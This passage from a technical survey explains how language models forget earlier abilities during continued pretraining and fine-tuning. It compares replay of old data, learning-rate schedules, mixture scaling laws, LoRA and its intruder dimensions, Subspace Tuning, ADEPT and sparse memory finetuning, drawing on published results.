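| Retrained on all data | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Without replay, the Pile loss rose by 0.27 in the English update and by 1.39 in the German one. With 1% replay, two thirds of the English rise and about half of the German one were prevented, and the model still learned the new data almost as well. The German update needed much more replay to bring the Pile loss close to its original level. With 50% replay, the model predicted the Pile slightly better than the retrained model did, but its German loss was 1.22, compared with 1.11 without replay.

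For their main comparisons, Ibrahim and colleagues used 5% old data for English and 25% for German. Higher shares gave a similar average of the old and new losses but left less room for new text. That average counts both corpora equally, so a developer who cares mainly about German might choose a smaller share. Differences between shares appear very early in training, so the researchers recommend trying several in short runs and comparing them on tests relevant to the model's intended use.

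### The updated model and the retrained one

The 10-billion-parameter model went through the English update with and without 5% replay. The benchmark average covers 13 scores, mostly for commonsense reasoning and factual knowledge.

| Training of the 10B model | Pile loss | SlimPajama loss | Benchmark average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile only | 1.75 | 2.24 | 43.5 | 27.3 |
| Updated, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 47.5 | 29.9 |
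| Updated, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 47.7 | 28.8 |
| Retrained on both corpora | 1.72 | 2.02 | 48.0 | 37.8 |

With replay, the updated model nearly matched the retrained one in average loss (1.89 against 1.87) and on the benchmarks. The update took 300 billion training tokens, while retraining took 600 billion, so a developer who already had the first model would need half as much computing. In the German case, the update took 200 billion tokens, compared with 500 billion for retraining.

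Replay reduced the rise in the Pile loss from 0.23 to 0.04 but hardly changed the benchmark average, which improved by four points even without replay. The benchmarks therefore support updating the model but provide little evidence that this update needed replay. The German experiment provides stronger evidence for replay. The smaller model's average on English benchmarks fell from 34.0 to 29.2 without replay but only to 32.5 with 25% replay, about the same as after retraining (32.4). Both updated models also did slightly better than the retrained one on a German sentence-completion test. The other German tests were too hard for models this small.

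On MMLU, the updated 10B model scored nine points lower than the retrained one. Forgetting is unlikely to be the reason, because the original model scored 27.3, close to the 25 expected from guessing on four-option questions. The retrained model gained an ability that the updated models did not. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that their models were trained on too little data, and note that another team's model improved on MMLU with the same techniques and 60% replay. They trained each model only once, so chance could also have contributed to the gap.

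Nearly all their tests involved a single update from one large, mixed corpus to another. Training on SlimPajama one domain at a time gave poor results, and they recommend mixing the domains where possible.

### A schedule that avoids re-warming

Since re-warming causes some forgetting, Ibrahim and colleagues also tried a schedule that never lets the main copy of the model decay fully. They call it an infinite schedule because the developer doesn't have to decide in advance how long training will last. It has four phases:

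1. The learning rate rises to its maximum, once only.
2. It falls gradually to a moderate constant value, $\eta_{\mathrm{const}}$.
3. It stays there for as long as new data keep arriving.
4. When the developer wants a finished model, the rate falls quickly to its minimum.

If $u$ is the fraction of the last phase completed, the rate during that phase is

$$\eta(u)=\eta_{\mathrm{const}}\left(\frac{\eta_{\min}}{\eta_{\mathrm{const}}}\right)^{u}.$$

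The developer saves a copy of the weights before this final decay and releases the model that results from it to users. The next update starts from the saved copy, with the learning rate still high enough for the model to learn quickly.

In a 300-billion-token training run, this schedule gave about the same final loss as the cosine schedule. It also did about as well as repeated cosine schedules when three sets of 100 billion tokens arrived in turn. But all three sets came from SlimPajama, so the experiment did not test whether the schedule reduces forgetting when the data change. The model also had only 405 million parameters. Over a very long run, a model might learn less well with a constant learning rate than with one that rises and falls. In a much larger example that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, DeepSeek resumed training from a copy of DeepSeek-V2 saved before the learning rate decayed,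 used 30% replay over 6 trillion tokens, and greatly improved the model's programming while keeping most of its general language ability.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, also found a large benefit from avoiding the restart. They trained models with 150 million parameters on general web text and 4 million tokens from a target field. Models trained with a separate learning-rate schedule for each stage would have needed 2.8 to 9.9 times as much target text to match those trained with one continuous schedule. Kotha and Liang urge developers to release copies of their models from before the final decay. Without such a copy, a hospital or bank has to re-warm the learning rate to adapt the model.

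### Predicting the replay share

Short trials show which replay share suits a particular model and corpus. Two groups have tried to predict the best share with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs and used to estimate the results of larger ones.

Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, predict the loss from the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$ and the share $r$ of the training text that comes from a given corpus:

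$$L(N,D,r)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,r^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}}+\frac{C}{(r+\epsilon)^{\gamma}}.$$

The other symbols are fitted constants, including $\eta$, which is not the learning rate here. The last term becomes large when $r$ is close to zero, because a model trained on almost none of a corpus predicts it badly. The team fits the formula twice, once for the loss on the new domain and once for the loss on general text. A developer can then look for the mixture that gives the lowest domain loss while keeping the general loss below a chosen limit.

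Que and colleagues tested this by training a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model on 10 billion tokens. They allowed its general loss to rise by at most 3%, from 2.860 to 2.946. The formula gave a mixture of 92.4% chemistry text and 7.6% general text. With that mixture, the general loss was 2.9445, compared with the predicted 2.9458.

They also considered a case with only 5 billion tokens of domain text, on music. They predicted that the best mixture would be 73.2% music, or about 1.8 billion tokens of general text alongside the 5 billion. Of the ten mixtures they tried, this one gave the lowest loss on music, 0.731, compared with 0.740 at 80% music and 0.749 at 20%. The differences between neighbouring mixtures were tiny, so the exact percentage matters little.

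*CMR Scaling Law* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter condition. The general loss usually rises at the start of continued pretraining and later falls. The paper requires it to start falling before training ends and to finish no more than 0.05 above its starting value. The critical mixture ratio is the largest share of domain text that meets both requirements, with general text making up the rest. For 20 billion tokens of training on financial text, the predicted ratio rose with model size, from 29.8% at 460 million parameters to 34.9% at 940 million, 41.4% at 1.6 billion and 47.8% at 3.1 billion.

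The critical ratio also depends on the domain. For academic papers it was 36.7% with the smallest model, probably because papers already made up about a tenth of the original corpus, a larger share than financial text. Longer training also raises the ratio, since the general loss has more time to come down again.

A developer would therefore replay about 8% general text in the chemistry example and 70% in the finance one. The limit on general loss was looser in the chemistry example, and the models and domains also differed. Even the 5% replay in the English update would have narrowly failed Gu and colleagues' test, because it left the smaller model's Pile loss 0.06 higher. The developer has to decide how much forgetting is acceptable, since that can't be derived from a scaling law. Both groups measured only loss, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues can't yet predict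 the ratio for a large model from experiments on small ones.

### Letting forgetting decide what to replay

A fixed share has another weakness, which is that the model forgets different things at different times. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, describe a method that chooses the old text as training proceeds. At each step, the program gathers twice as many passages as the batch can hold, half of them old and half new. It gives each passage $x$ a score:

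$$\rho(x)=\begin{cases}\ell_{\mathrm{now}}(x)-\ell_{\mathrm{specialist}}(x) & \text{for new text,}\\[2pt] \ell_{\mathrm{now}}(x)-\ell_{\mathrm{original}}(x) & \text{for old text.}\end{cases}$$

The specialist is a copy of the model that the team already trained on the new domain, with no protection against forgetting. A new passage's score therefore estimates how much the model still has to learn from it. An old passage's score is how much worse the model has become at predicting it. The highest-scoring passages fill the batch.

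Suppose a legal passage has a loss of 2.0 under the current model and 1.6 under the specialist, so it scores 0.4. A second legal passage scores 0.1. The loss on an old mathematics passage has risen from 1.2 to 1.5, so it scores 0.3, while the loss on an old news passage has not changed, so it scores zero. If there is room for two passages, the program picks the first legal passage and the mathematics one. At the start, no old text has become harder to predict, so none is replayed. The share of old text grows as the model learns the new domain and begins to forget, and it reached 19–32% by the end of the experiments.

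The team tested the method on legal and German text with Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, whose original training data were available. The model learned the legal text as well as it did with 10% fixed replay, but its general loss rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, and it lost 4.9 points on general tasks instead of 6.7. On German, it forgot roughly as much as with 32% fixed replay but learned more. During the German training, the program sampled the kinds of text most vulnerable to forgetting at up to 2.1 times their share of the old data. It sampled mathematics textbooks, which the model retained well, less often.

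Most of the benefit came from making old and new text compete for the same places in the training data. Choosing passages by score while keeping the share of old text fixed helped much less, even when that share equalled Replay on Demand's average.

Qwen3.5's original training data are not public, so the team replayed Nemotron's data. The method still reduced the rise in general loss, from 0.075 to 0.031 in the legal test with the 9-billion-parameter model, but its advantage on general tasks was smaller. One likely reason is that Nemotron's data imperfectly represent what Qwen learned in training.

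Replay on Demand also needs extra computing. The developer must first train the specialist, then run the model over twice as much text as it trains on. Part of this work can move to a smaller model. The team recorded the batches the method had chosen for a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron and used them to train one with 30 billion parameters. The larger model's general loss rose by 0.076, compared with 0.130 under 32% fixed replay, although its accuracy on general tasks fell slightly more (2.7 points against 2.3). The method's main advantage over a well-chosen fixed share is that the developer doesn't have to find that share by trial and error.

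### Replay in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually involves far less text than an update from the web, and may need much less replay. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) trained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 12 domains, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens from each. They stopped fine-tuning when the model did best on unseen text from the domain. With as little as 1% pretraining data in the mixture, the models largely avoided forgetting and learned the new domain about as well as without it. This 1% is a share of the whole training mixture, unlike the 1% in the T0 experiment.

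Across 1,500 fine-tuning runs, they found that a simple formula predicts the loss on pretraining text afterwards:

$$L_{\mathrm{pt}}=L_{\mathrm{pt}}^{0}+\frac{A\,D_{\mathrm{ft}}^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}}+E.$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{pt}}^{0}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D_{\mathrm{ft}}$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters and $p$ is the share of pretraining text. The other constants depend on the domain. Forgetting increases with the amount of fine-tuning data because the model trains for longer before it stops improving. Larger models forget less. Replay has the same effect in the formula as multiplying $N$ by $1+Bp$.

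For a set of mathematics problems, which differed greatly from the pretraining text, $B$ is 9,135 and $\alpha$ is 0.74, so one per cent replay divides the middle term by $(1+91.35)^{0.74}$, or about 28. For Wikipedia, which was more like the pretraining text, $B$ is 287 and $\alpha$ is 0.53, and the same replay only halves the term. Replay is therefore most useful when the new text differs most from the pretraining text. The constant $E$ is about 0.05 in every domain and does not depend on the replay share. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to a learning rate above the final pretraining rate, the same effect Ibrahim and colleagues saw when they re-warmed a model on the Pile.

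Very little old text is necessary. In one run, the model reached its best point after about 1,800 steps, having seen only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining data. When Bethune and colleagues limited the supply further and fine-tuned for a long time, the model saw the same old passages many times and began to overfit to them. They measured only loss, on models much smaller than most organisations fine-tune, so it is unclear whether 1% old text would also protect skills such as following instructions.

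Replay can also improve performance on the new task, as the music example suggested. In Kotha and Liang's small models, adding general web text to fine-tuning reduced the loss on the target field, even though less of the training was on that field. Without replay, a model would have needed up to 1.87 times as many target tokens to reach the same loss, though only 1.09 times as many for program code. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay helps because it slightly reduces the instability at the start of fine-tuning and makes the model less likely to overfit to a small sample.

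They then tested two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, replaying public text similar to Llama's training data in place of the data itself, though a model can also write its own replay text. Mixing in general instructions improved the chat version's accuracy at web navigation, which was 32.9% without replay, by up to 4.5%. Mixing general web text into training on 200 million Basque tokens improved accuracy on questions in Basque by up to 2%. Web navigation data and Basque text are probably both rare in Llama's original training data.

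These gains require more compute. If a developer keeps all the target data and makes old text a share $\rho$ of the training mix, training takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps, or twice as many at 50% replay. The extra compute is usually available in fine-tuning, where target data tends to be scarcer than compute.

### Adding the new domain to pretraining

When Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the target data into pretraining, replay during fine-tuning no longer helped. Placing some target data in each stage worked best for mathematics and instruction-following, but replay alone did equally well for code.

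Early exposure can also protect what a model learns later. *Mix Early, Forget Less* (2026) reports that a model forgets less in later training if data relevant to the target capability make up a few per cent of the pretraining mixture. This held for specialised domains and for instruction tuning. Replay and dropout brought further gains.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the idea on models with 135 million parameters, in four training pipelines. Each model learned a capability after pretraining and was then fine-tuned again on different data. Models that had already been trained on the capability's data during pretraining retained it better, and they achieved a better trade-off between keeping it and learning the new material. Early exposure may build the capability into the model's internal representations, instead of adding it as a late adjustment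 that further training can easily undo.

*Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) analyses a related approach, mixing random or generic text into the training on new facts so that the model forgets fewer of them during later training. Developers can do this at any stage, but only the organisation that pretrains a model can put hospital notes or legal documents into its pretraining data. An organisation that downloads a finished model has to rely on replay and a suitable learning rate.

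### An update without deliberate replay

Some updates cause little forgetting even without a protective method. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that forgetting during continued training depends on the training conditions and is not inevitable. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, for example, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on educational web pages collected after each model's original data ended. For most of the models, the pages came from about 16 months of web crawls. After the update, each model's average accuracy on 13 general tasks was within 0.01 of its original score.

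Five of the six models improved at answering questions about recent news, and five also improved on news from before their original data ended. The largest loss on any general task was 0.06, on commonsense questions, in the OLMo 2 family, which also gained the most on recent news.

The new data contained a good deal of old data, although the team added none deliberately. Only about 30–40% of the web addresses in each crawl were new. Earlier crawls had already visited the rest, though some of those pages had changed since. Öncel and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to implicit replay and give it as the main reason the models improved on older news. They argue that the overlap makes the test realistic, because a developer can't remove all the old material from a new crawl when the original training data are secret. Removing duplicates across crawls had also lowered data quality in earlier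 work.

The test was also mild in other ways. The new text was English web text, like much of the original training data, and the main update used only 6 billion tokens, compared with 2 to 15 trillion in the original pretraining. The team tried between two and nine learning rates for each model and reported the best. At the highest rates, forgetting matched learning in some models and exceeded it in others. The English update by Ibrahim and colleagues also left benchmark scores intact without replay, but their German update did not. A bank or hospital whose documents are very unlike ordinary web pages can't assume its model will be equally stable.

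Many individual answers also changed even though the averages stayed stable. On true-or-false questions about older news, OLMo 2 7B went from wrong to right on 26.0% and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Some of these changes must reflect guessing, but across models and settings, those that gained more correct answers also lost more, and no setting produced large gains with almost no losses. Each model went through only one update, and these losses might accumulate if a developer repeated the process every year.

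## Llama 2 tuned on code and mathematics, with LoRA and in full

Replay limits forgetting by changing the training data. LoRA restricts how the weights can change, although developers mostly use it to save memory. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) measured how this restriction affects learning and forgetting. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on code and on mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction tuning for each subject, and compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in every case.

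### LoRA's arithmetic

For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the full form of LoRA's correction includes a scaling factor:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix. The developer chooses the scaling constant $\alpha$ and the rank $r$, which is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ terms. Each term depends on one direction in the layer's input and changes the output along one direction. At rank 16, the correction can depend on at most 16 input directions, however long training lasts.

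A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, LoRA instead trains $16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$ numbers, or 0.8% as many. At rank 256, it trains 12.5% as many.

LoRA's memory saving comes mostly from the optimiser. In single precision, training a weight with Adam takes 16 bytes: four for the weight, four for its gradient and eight for Adam's two running averages. A frozen weight takes only four. For 7 billion weights, full fine-tuning therefore takes about 112 gigabytes and low-rank LoRA little more than 28, excluding the memory used to process text. With standard software and the same batch size, LoRA tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning.

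### Continued pretraining

For code, Biderman and colleagues used up to 20 billion tokens of Python programs. For mathematics, they used 14.7 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, repeating some to reach 20 billion. They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests, and with the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Their general score is the average accuracy on three sets of commonsense and science questions. The table shows how the HumanEval and general scores changed during training on code.

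| Tokens of code | Full: HumanEval | Full: general | Rank-256 LoRA: HumanEval | Rank-256 LoRA: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.172 | 0.625 | 0.143 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.218 | 0.599 | 0.159 | 0.636 |
| 8 billion | 0.258 | 0.583 | 0.208 | 0.630 |
| 20 billion | 0.263 | 0.545 | 0.224 | 0.617 |

After 20 billion tokens, full training scored higher than LoRA on HumanEval (0.263 against 0.224), but LoRA scored higher on general ability (0.617 against 0.545). Much of this seven-point gap in general ability disappears when the two methods are compared at similar HumanEval scores. Full training reached 0.218 on HumanEval after 4 billion tokens, a fifth of the text LoRA needed to reach 0.224, and its general score was then 0.599, less than two points below LoRA's final score.

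In mathematics, LoRA had no such advantage. After 20 billion tokens, full training scored 0.293 on GSM8K and rank-256 LoRA scored 0.202, while their general scores were almost the same (0.618 and 0.616). Lower ranks learned even less, and at rank 16 the GSM8K score barely changed during the run.

### Instruction tuning

The instruction datasets were much smaller, with 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers and 103 million tokens of mathematics problems with worked solutions. The team trained separate models for one to 16 passes over each set.

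On code, rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning, scoring 0.498 on HumanEval after four passes against 0.497 for full fine-tuning after eight. Its general score was 0.631, against 0.446 for full fine-tuning, a far larger difference than in continued pretraining. The extra passes explain only part of this difference, since full fine-tuning had already fallen to 0.512 after four. LoRA needed a high rank to match full fine-tuning on code, as ranks 16 and 64 scored only 0.358 and 0.417 on HumanEval after four passes. When the team sampled more varied programs, full fine-tuning solved more problems than rank-256 LoRA unless the models had many attempts at each one.

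After two passes over the mathematics data, full fine-tuning scored 0.641 on GSM8K, with a general score of 0.599. Rank-256 LoRA had the same general score after four passes but scored 0.625 on GSM8K. This favours full fine-tuning, though by only about 21 of the 1,319 test questions.

Instruction tuning caused more forgetting than continued pretraining, even with far fewer tokens. Full fine-tuning for sixteen passes over the programming questions, about 1.2 billion tokens in total, lowered the general score to 0.414, compared with 0.545 after 20 billion tokens of Python. Repetition probably explains much of the difference. With rank-256 LoRA, the general score fell from 0.659 after two passes over the questions to 0.631 after four and 0.552 after eight. The two kinds of training also differed in learning rate, which for LoRA was ten times higher in instruction tuning than in continued pretraining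 on code.

Training on more varied instructions harmed general ability much less. The team also trained Llama 2 on Tülu-v2-mix, about 326,000 examples that include conversations, science, mathematics and code. After six passes, the general score was 0.621 with full fine-tuning and 0.657 with rank-16 LoRA. All the LoRA models scored close to full fine-tuning on a conversation test, although that test has only 80 questions.

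### The frontier for each subject

A model that changes less will forget less, so a fair comparison has to consider learning and forgetting together. The learning-forgetting frontier is the set of best available combinations of new ability gained and old ability kept. For code, LoRA had the better frontier in both kinds of training, except at the highest HumanEval scores from continued pretraining. For mathematics, full fine-tuning had the better frontier. After 4 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, it scored 0.224 on GSM8K with a general score of 0.629, while LoRA's best result, after 16 billion tokens, was 0.203 with a general score of 0.620.

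The likely reason is that code differs more from the original training data than mathematics does. The mathematical web pages consist largely of English sentences, so training on them also gives the model practice in ordinary language, and even full fine-tuning caused little forgetting. LoRA's restriction therefore had little forgetting to prevent, but it still slowed learning. Python looks much less like ordinary prose, so there was more forgetting to prevent. Biderman and colleagues note that every dataset gave a different pattern, and two subjects are too few to establish a rule.

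They also examined why LoRA learned less from raw code than full training did. They subtracted the original weights from the fully trained ones and measured the rank of the difference. After only 250 million tokens, it was 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA ranks. A low-rank correction may therefore be too small for what the model has to learn. However, they showed that random noise also produces a high-rank change, and they accept that a good low-rank solution could exist even if ordinary training doesn't find it.

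*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* recommends using LoRA for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining, with a rank of 256 if memory allows and $\alpha$ set to twice the rank. LoRA's best learning rates were about ten times those of full fine-tuning, and its results were more sensitive to the learning rate. Weight decay and dropout, two common forms of regularisation, did not protect the model's general ability as well as LoRA did.

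### Equal learning and intruder dimensions

The results for code instructions suggest that LoRA does more than slow learning down. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) tested this further by training RoBERTa on six classification tasks, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, until the two had similar accuracy. On a task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, for example, full fine-tuning scored 87.5% and rank-8 LoRA 87.0%. On every task, loss on the kind of text RoBERTa was pretrained on still rose less with LoRA, so learning less can't be the only reason LoRA forgets less.

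The team then compared the weights, using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

The layer measures how much of its input lies along $v_i$, multiplies that amount by the strength $\sigma_i$ and adds the result to its output along $u_i$. The leading directions, those with the largest strengths, have the most influence on what the layer does. Full fine-tuning changed these directions only slightly. LoRA often added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals. Shuttleworth and colleagues call such a direction $y$ an intruder dimension if

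$$\max_i\,\lvert\cos(y, x_i)\rvert < \epsilon,$$

where the $x_i$ are the original directions and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. The original directions together span the whole space, so it may seem odd that a new one could be unlike them all. But in 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all of them has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

The fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruders among the ten strongest directions of each matrix. Llama 2 models trained with LoRA had them at ranks up to at least 256, and a mathematics model trained at rank 2,048 had none. To find out whether intruders cause forgetting, the team weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training:

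$$W' = W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma\,u v^{\top}.$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 leaves the intruder unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes it. In a RoBERTa model trained to spot duplicate questions, a $\lambda$ of 0.7 undid 33% of the forgetting without affecting accuracy. In a rank-256 Llama 2 model trained on mathematics problems, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 undid 25% of the forgetting and raised accuracy by 1.8%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength instead increased forgetting. These results are good evidence that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting. Intruders also carry some of what the model has learned, since at rank 16 a $\lambda$ of 0.3 lowered the mathematics model's accuracy by 15%.

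LoRA does not always cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning. At high learning rates, RoBERTa tuned with LoRA acquired many intruders and forgot more than it did with full fine-tuning, though its accuracy on the new task was similar. Keeping $\alpha$ at 8 for every rank, as some developers do, also produced more intruders and forgetting than setting it to twice the rank.

The order reversed again when RoBERTa learned the six tasks one after another. The team merged each LoRA correction into the weights before starting the next task, so intruders accumulated. Performance on earlier tasks then fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks, even though the team retrained the final classification layer before each test. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping a separate LoRA correction for each task. This may work better for a hospital that wants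 several skills from one model, but it would need to load the right correction for every request. The experiment used only RoBERTa and classification tasks, so it does not show whether the same would happen in a large generative model.

### Leaving the leading directions alone

LoRA limits the rank of the change but lets training choose the directions. LaLoRA adds a penalty for harmful changes but does not rule them out. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, proposed a stricter method, Subspace Tuning, which prevents training from changing the leading directions at all. It computes the singular directions of each original matrix, protects the strongest $k$ and passes every update $\Delta W$ through a projection:

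$$\Pi(\Delta W) = (I - U_kU_k^{\top})\,\Delta W\,(I - V_kV_k^{\top}).$$

$U_k$ and $V_k$ contain the protected output and input directions. Suppose a matrix has just two directions on each side and the first is protected. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.3 & 0.2\\ 0.1 & 0.4\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The method keeps only the part of the weight change that maps unprotected input directions to unprotected output directions. It needs no old data because it uses the weights to estimate which directions matter.

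The team usually protected 99% of the directions. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that leaves 41 free directions on each side, so training can adjust only 41 × 41 = 1,681 independent numbers in total, far fewer than with rank-16 LoRA. Non-square matrices leave more room. To loosen this limit, the program can recompute the directions from the current weights at regular intervals. Previously protected directions may then become partly free, which helps learning but weakens the protection of the original model.

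The projection has to come after the optimiser. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, which pushes part of a projected gradient back into the protected directions. In a small test, Chavan and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight short sentences. When they projected only the gradient, 69% of the final change still lay in protected directions. When they projected Adam's finished update, none did, and the loss on unrelated sentences rose by 0.13, compared with 13.0 in unrestricted training.

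The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning, separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine. One comparison was with OPLoRA, an earlier method that places a LoRA correction between similar projections but normally protects far fewer directions. The table gives scores averaged over the four fields. General ability is the average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

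| Training of Qwen3-8B | New field | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 75.8 | 37.6 |
| OPLoRA, its usual settings | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| OPLoRA, 99% protected | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| Subspace Tuning, fixed directions | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| Subspace Tuning, recomputed every 10 steps | 79.5 | 74.9 |

With fixed directions, Subspace Tuning matched full fine-tuning in the new field and lost only 1.4 points of general ability. Recomputing the directions every ten steps added almost four points in the new field but lowered general ability by nearly five. Protecting 99% of the directions brought OPLoRA much closer to Subspace Tuning, so a large part of the benefit comes from how much of each matrix the method protects.

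Subspace Tuning can also be combined with self-distillation, which trains the model on its own answers. With directions recomputed every ten steps, the combination raised the average general ability score from about 60 to 79, while the score in the new fields stayed at about 80.

These results look more dramatic than they might have otherwise because full fine-tuning collapsed, solving none of the programming problems after training on medicine. Chavan and colleagues used one learning rate for nearly all these runs rather than tuning it for each method, although Biderman and colleagues had found careful tuning crucial. In a separate test with three learning rates, full fine-tuning scored highest on finance at the lowest rate. Subspace Tuning retained general ability more reliably across the settings, but its lead over a carefully tuned baseline is still uncertain.

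The advantage was also smaller with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older chat model. Training it to use software tools lowered its general score from 68.5 to 57.2 with full fine-tuning and to 62.9 with Subspace Tuning, and both methods scored 70.1 on the new task. On science, protecting 99% of the directions kept the model from learning enough, so the team protected 90% instead. Its general score was then 62.8, no better than the 63.0 after full fine-tuning.

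Larger models benefited more. After five passes over the science data, general ability fell by 8.0 points in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but by 0.9 points in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Full fine-tuning lowered it by at least 30 points at every size.

The method also helped when Qwen3-8B learned finance, pathology and science in turn. With full fine-tuning, accuracy dropped by 28 points on pathology and 18 on science during the finance stage, and accuracy on finance later dropped by nine. With Subspace Tuning, accuracy on all three stayed much closer to the levels reached in training. The projection added 1.5% to each step's time. Recomputing the directions every ten steps raised the total added time to 38%, or about 5% if eight GPUs shared the work.

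### Adding layers for the new domain

Subspace Tuning fits the new material into space that the original weights barely use. *ADEPT* creates new space by copying some of the model's layers. To choose them, the program removes one layer at a time and measures how much the loss rises on a sample of general text and instructions:

$$I^{(l)} = L_{\text{without layer } l} - L_{\text{full model}}.$$

It copies the layers with the smallest rise, which in the Qwen3 models tended to be later in the network. Each copy runs alongside its original, and its output weights start at zero, so the enlarged model at first behaves exactly like the old one. Training on the new domain then takes place in the added layers.

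The program also gives each unit in a new layer, such as one of its attention matrices, its own learning rate:

$$\eta_U = 2\,(1 - I_U)\,\eta.$$

$I_U$ is the unit's estimated importance for general ability. A unit with an importance of 0.9 learns at 0.2 times the base rate, and one with an importance of 0.1 learns at 1.8 times that rate. The program recalculates the importance during training by multiplying each weight by its gradient and averaging the products over the unit. Unlike EWC's formula, the published formula doesn't use squares or absolute values, so positive and negative products can cancel out.

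The table compares results after continued pretraining. General knowledge is the MMLU score. The new-domain test is GSM8K for the two mathematics models and CMB, a set of Chinese medical questions, for the medical model. LLaMA-Pro is an earlier method that adds new layers at regular intervals instead of choosing where they go.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B: general | Qwen3-1.7B: maths | Qwen3-8B: general | Qwen3-8B: maths | Llama 3 8B: general | Llama 3 8B: medicine |
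|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.6 | 57.6 | 76.9 | 70.0 | 65.3 | 35.6 |
| Full training | 60.1 | 51.9 | 74.9 | 80.2 | 59.2 | 61.7 |
| Replay | 60.7 | 54.7 | 75.2 | 81.1 | 60.0 | 61.7 |
| LoRA | 60.1 | 59.5 | 75.7 | 82.9 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| LLaMA-Pro | 61.5 | 60.0 | 76.2 | 81.0 | 64.2 | 47.1 |
| ADEPT | 62.6 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 83.9 | 65.2 | 61.8 |

ADEPT kept general knowledge almost unchanged in all three models. The smallest model gained 13 points in mathematics with ADEPT but got worse with full training. Llama 3 learned no more medicine with ADEPT than with full training, but it avoided the six-point loss of general knowledge that full training caused. LoRA and LLaMA-Pro also preserved most of Llama 3's general score, but the model learned only about half as much medicine with them.

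The experiments that removed parts of the method are less informative. Removing the separate learning rates lowered the smallest model's scores after medical training by about one point on both MMLU and CMB. A second version left out the new layers and trained the chosen original layers directly. Its published scores for that model are identical to the LoRA scores in the main comparison, which suggests an error in one of the tables. Training with the method took less than half as long as full training, but the extra layers remain in the finished model, so every answer takes more computation.

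### Writing facts into a few memory slots

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) went further in separating new knowledge from old. It used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a memory layer replaces one of the feed-forward layers. The memory has a million slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, the layer compares its input with the keys, picks the 32 best matches in each of four parallel lookups and outputs a weighted average of their values. Each token therefore uses only a small part of the memory.

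Training all the slots that a batch of text uses still caused considerable forgetting, because some of them serve general purposes such as grammar. The program therefore looks for slots that the new text uses often and other text uses rarely. It scores each slot $i$ with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

$$s_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{N+1}{n_i+1}.$$

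Here $c_i$ is the number of times the current batch uses the slot, and $n_i$ is the number of $N$ batches of general web text that use it. If $N$ is 1,000, a slot that accounts for 1% of the current batch's uses and appears in nine general batches scores about 0.046, while one that accounts for 3% but appears in 900 general batches scores about 0.003. The method updates the values of the highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model.

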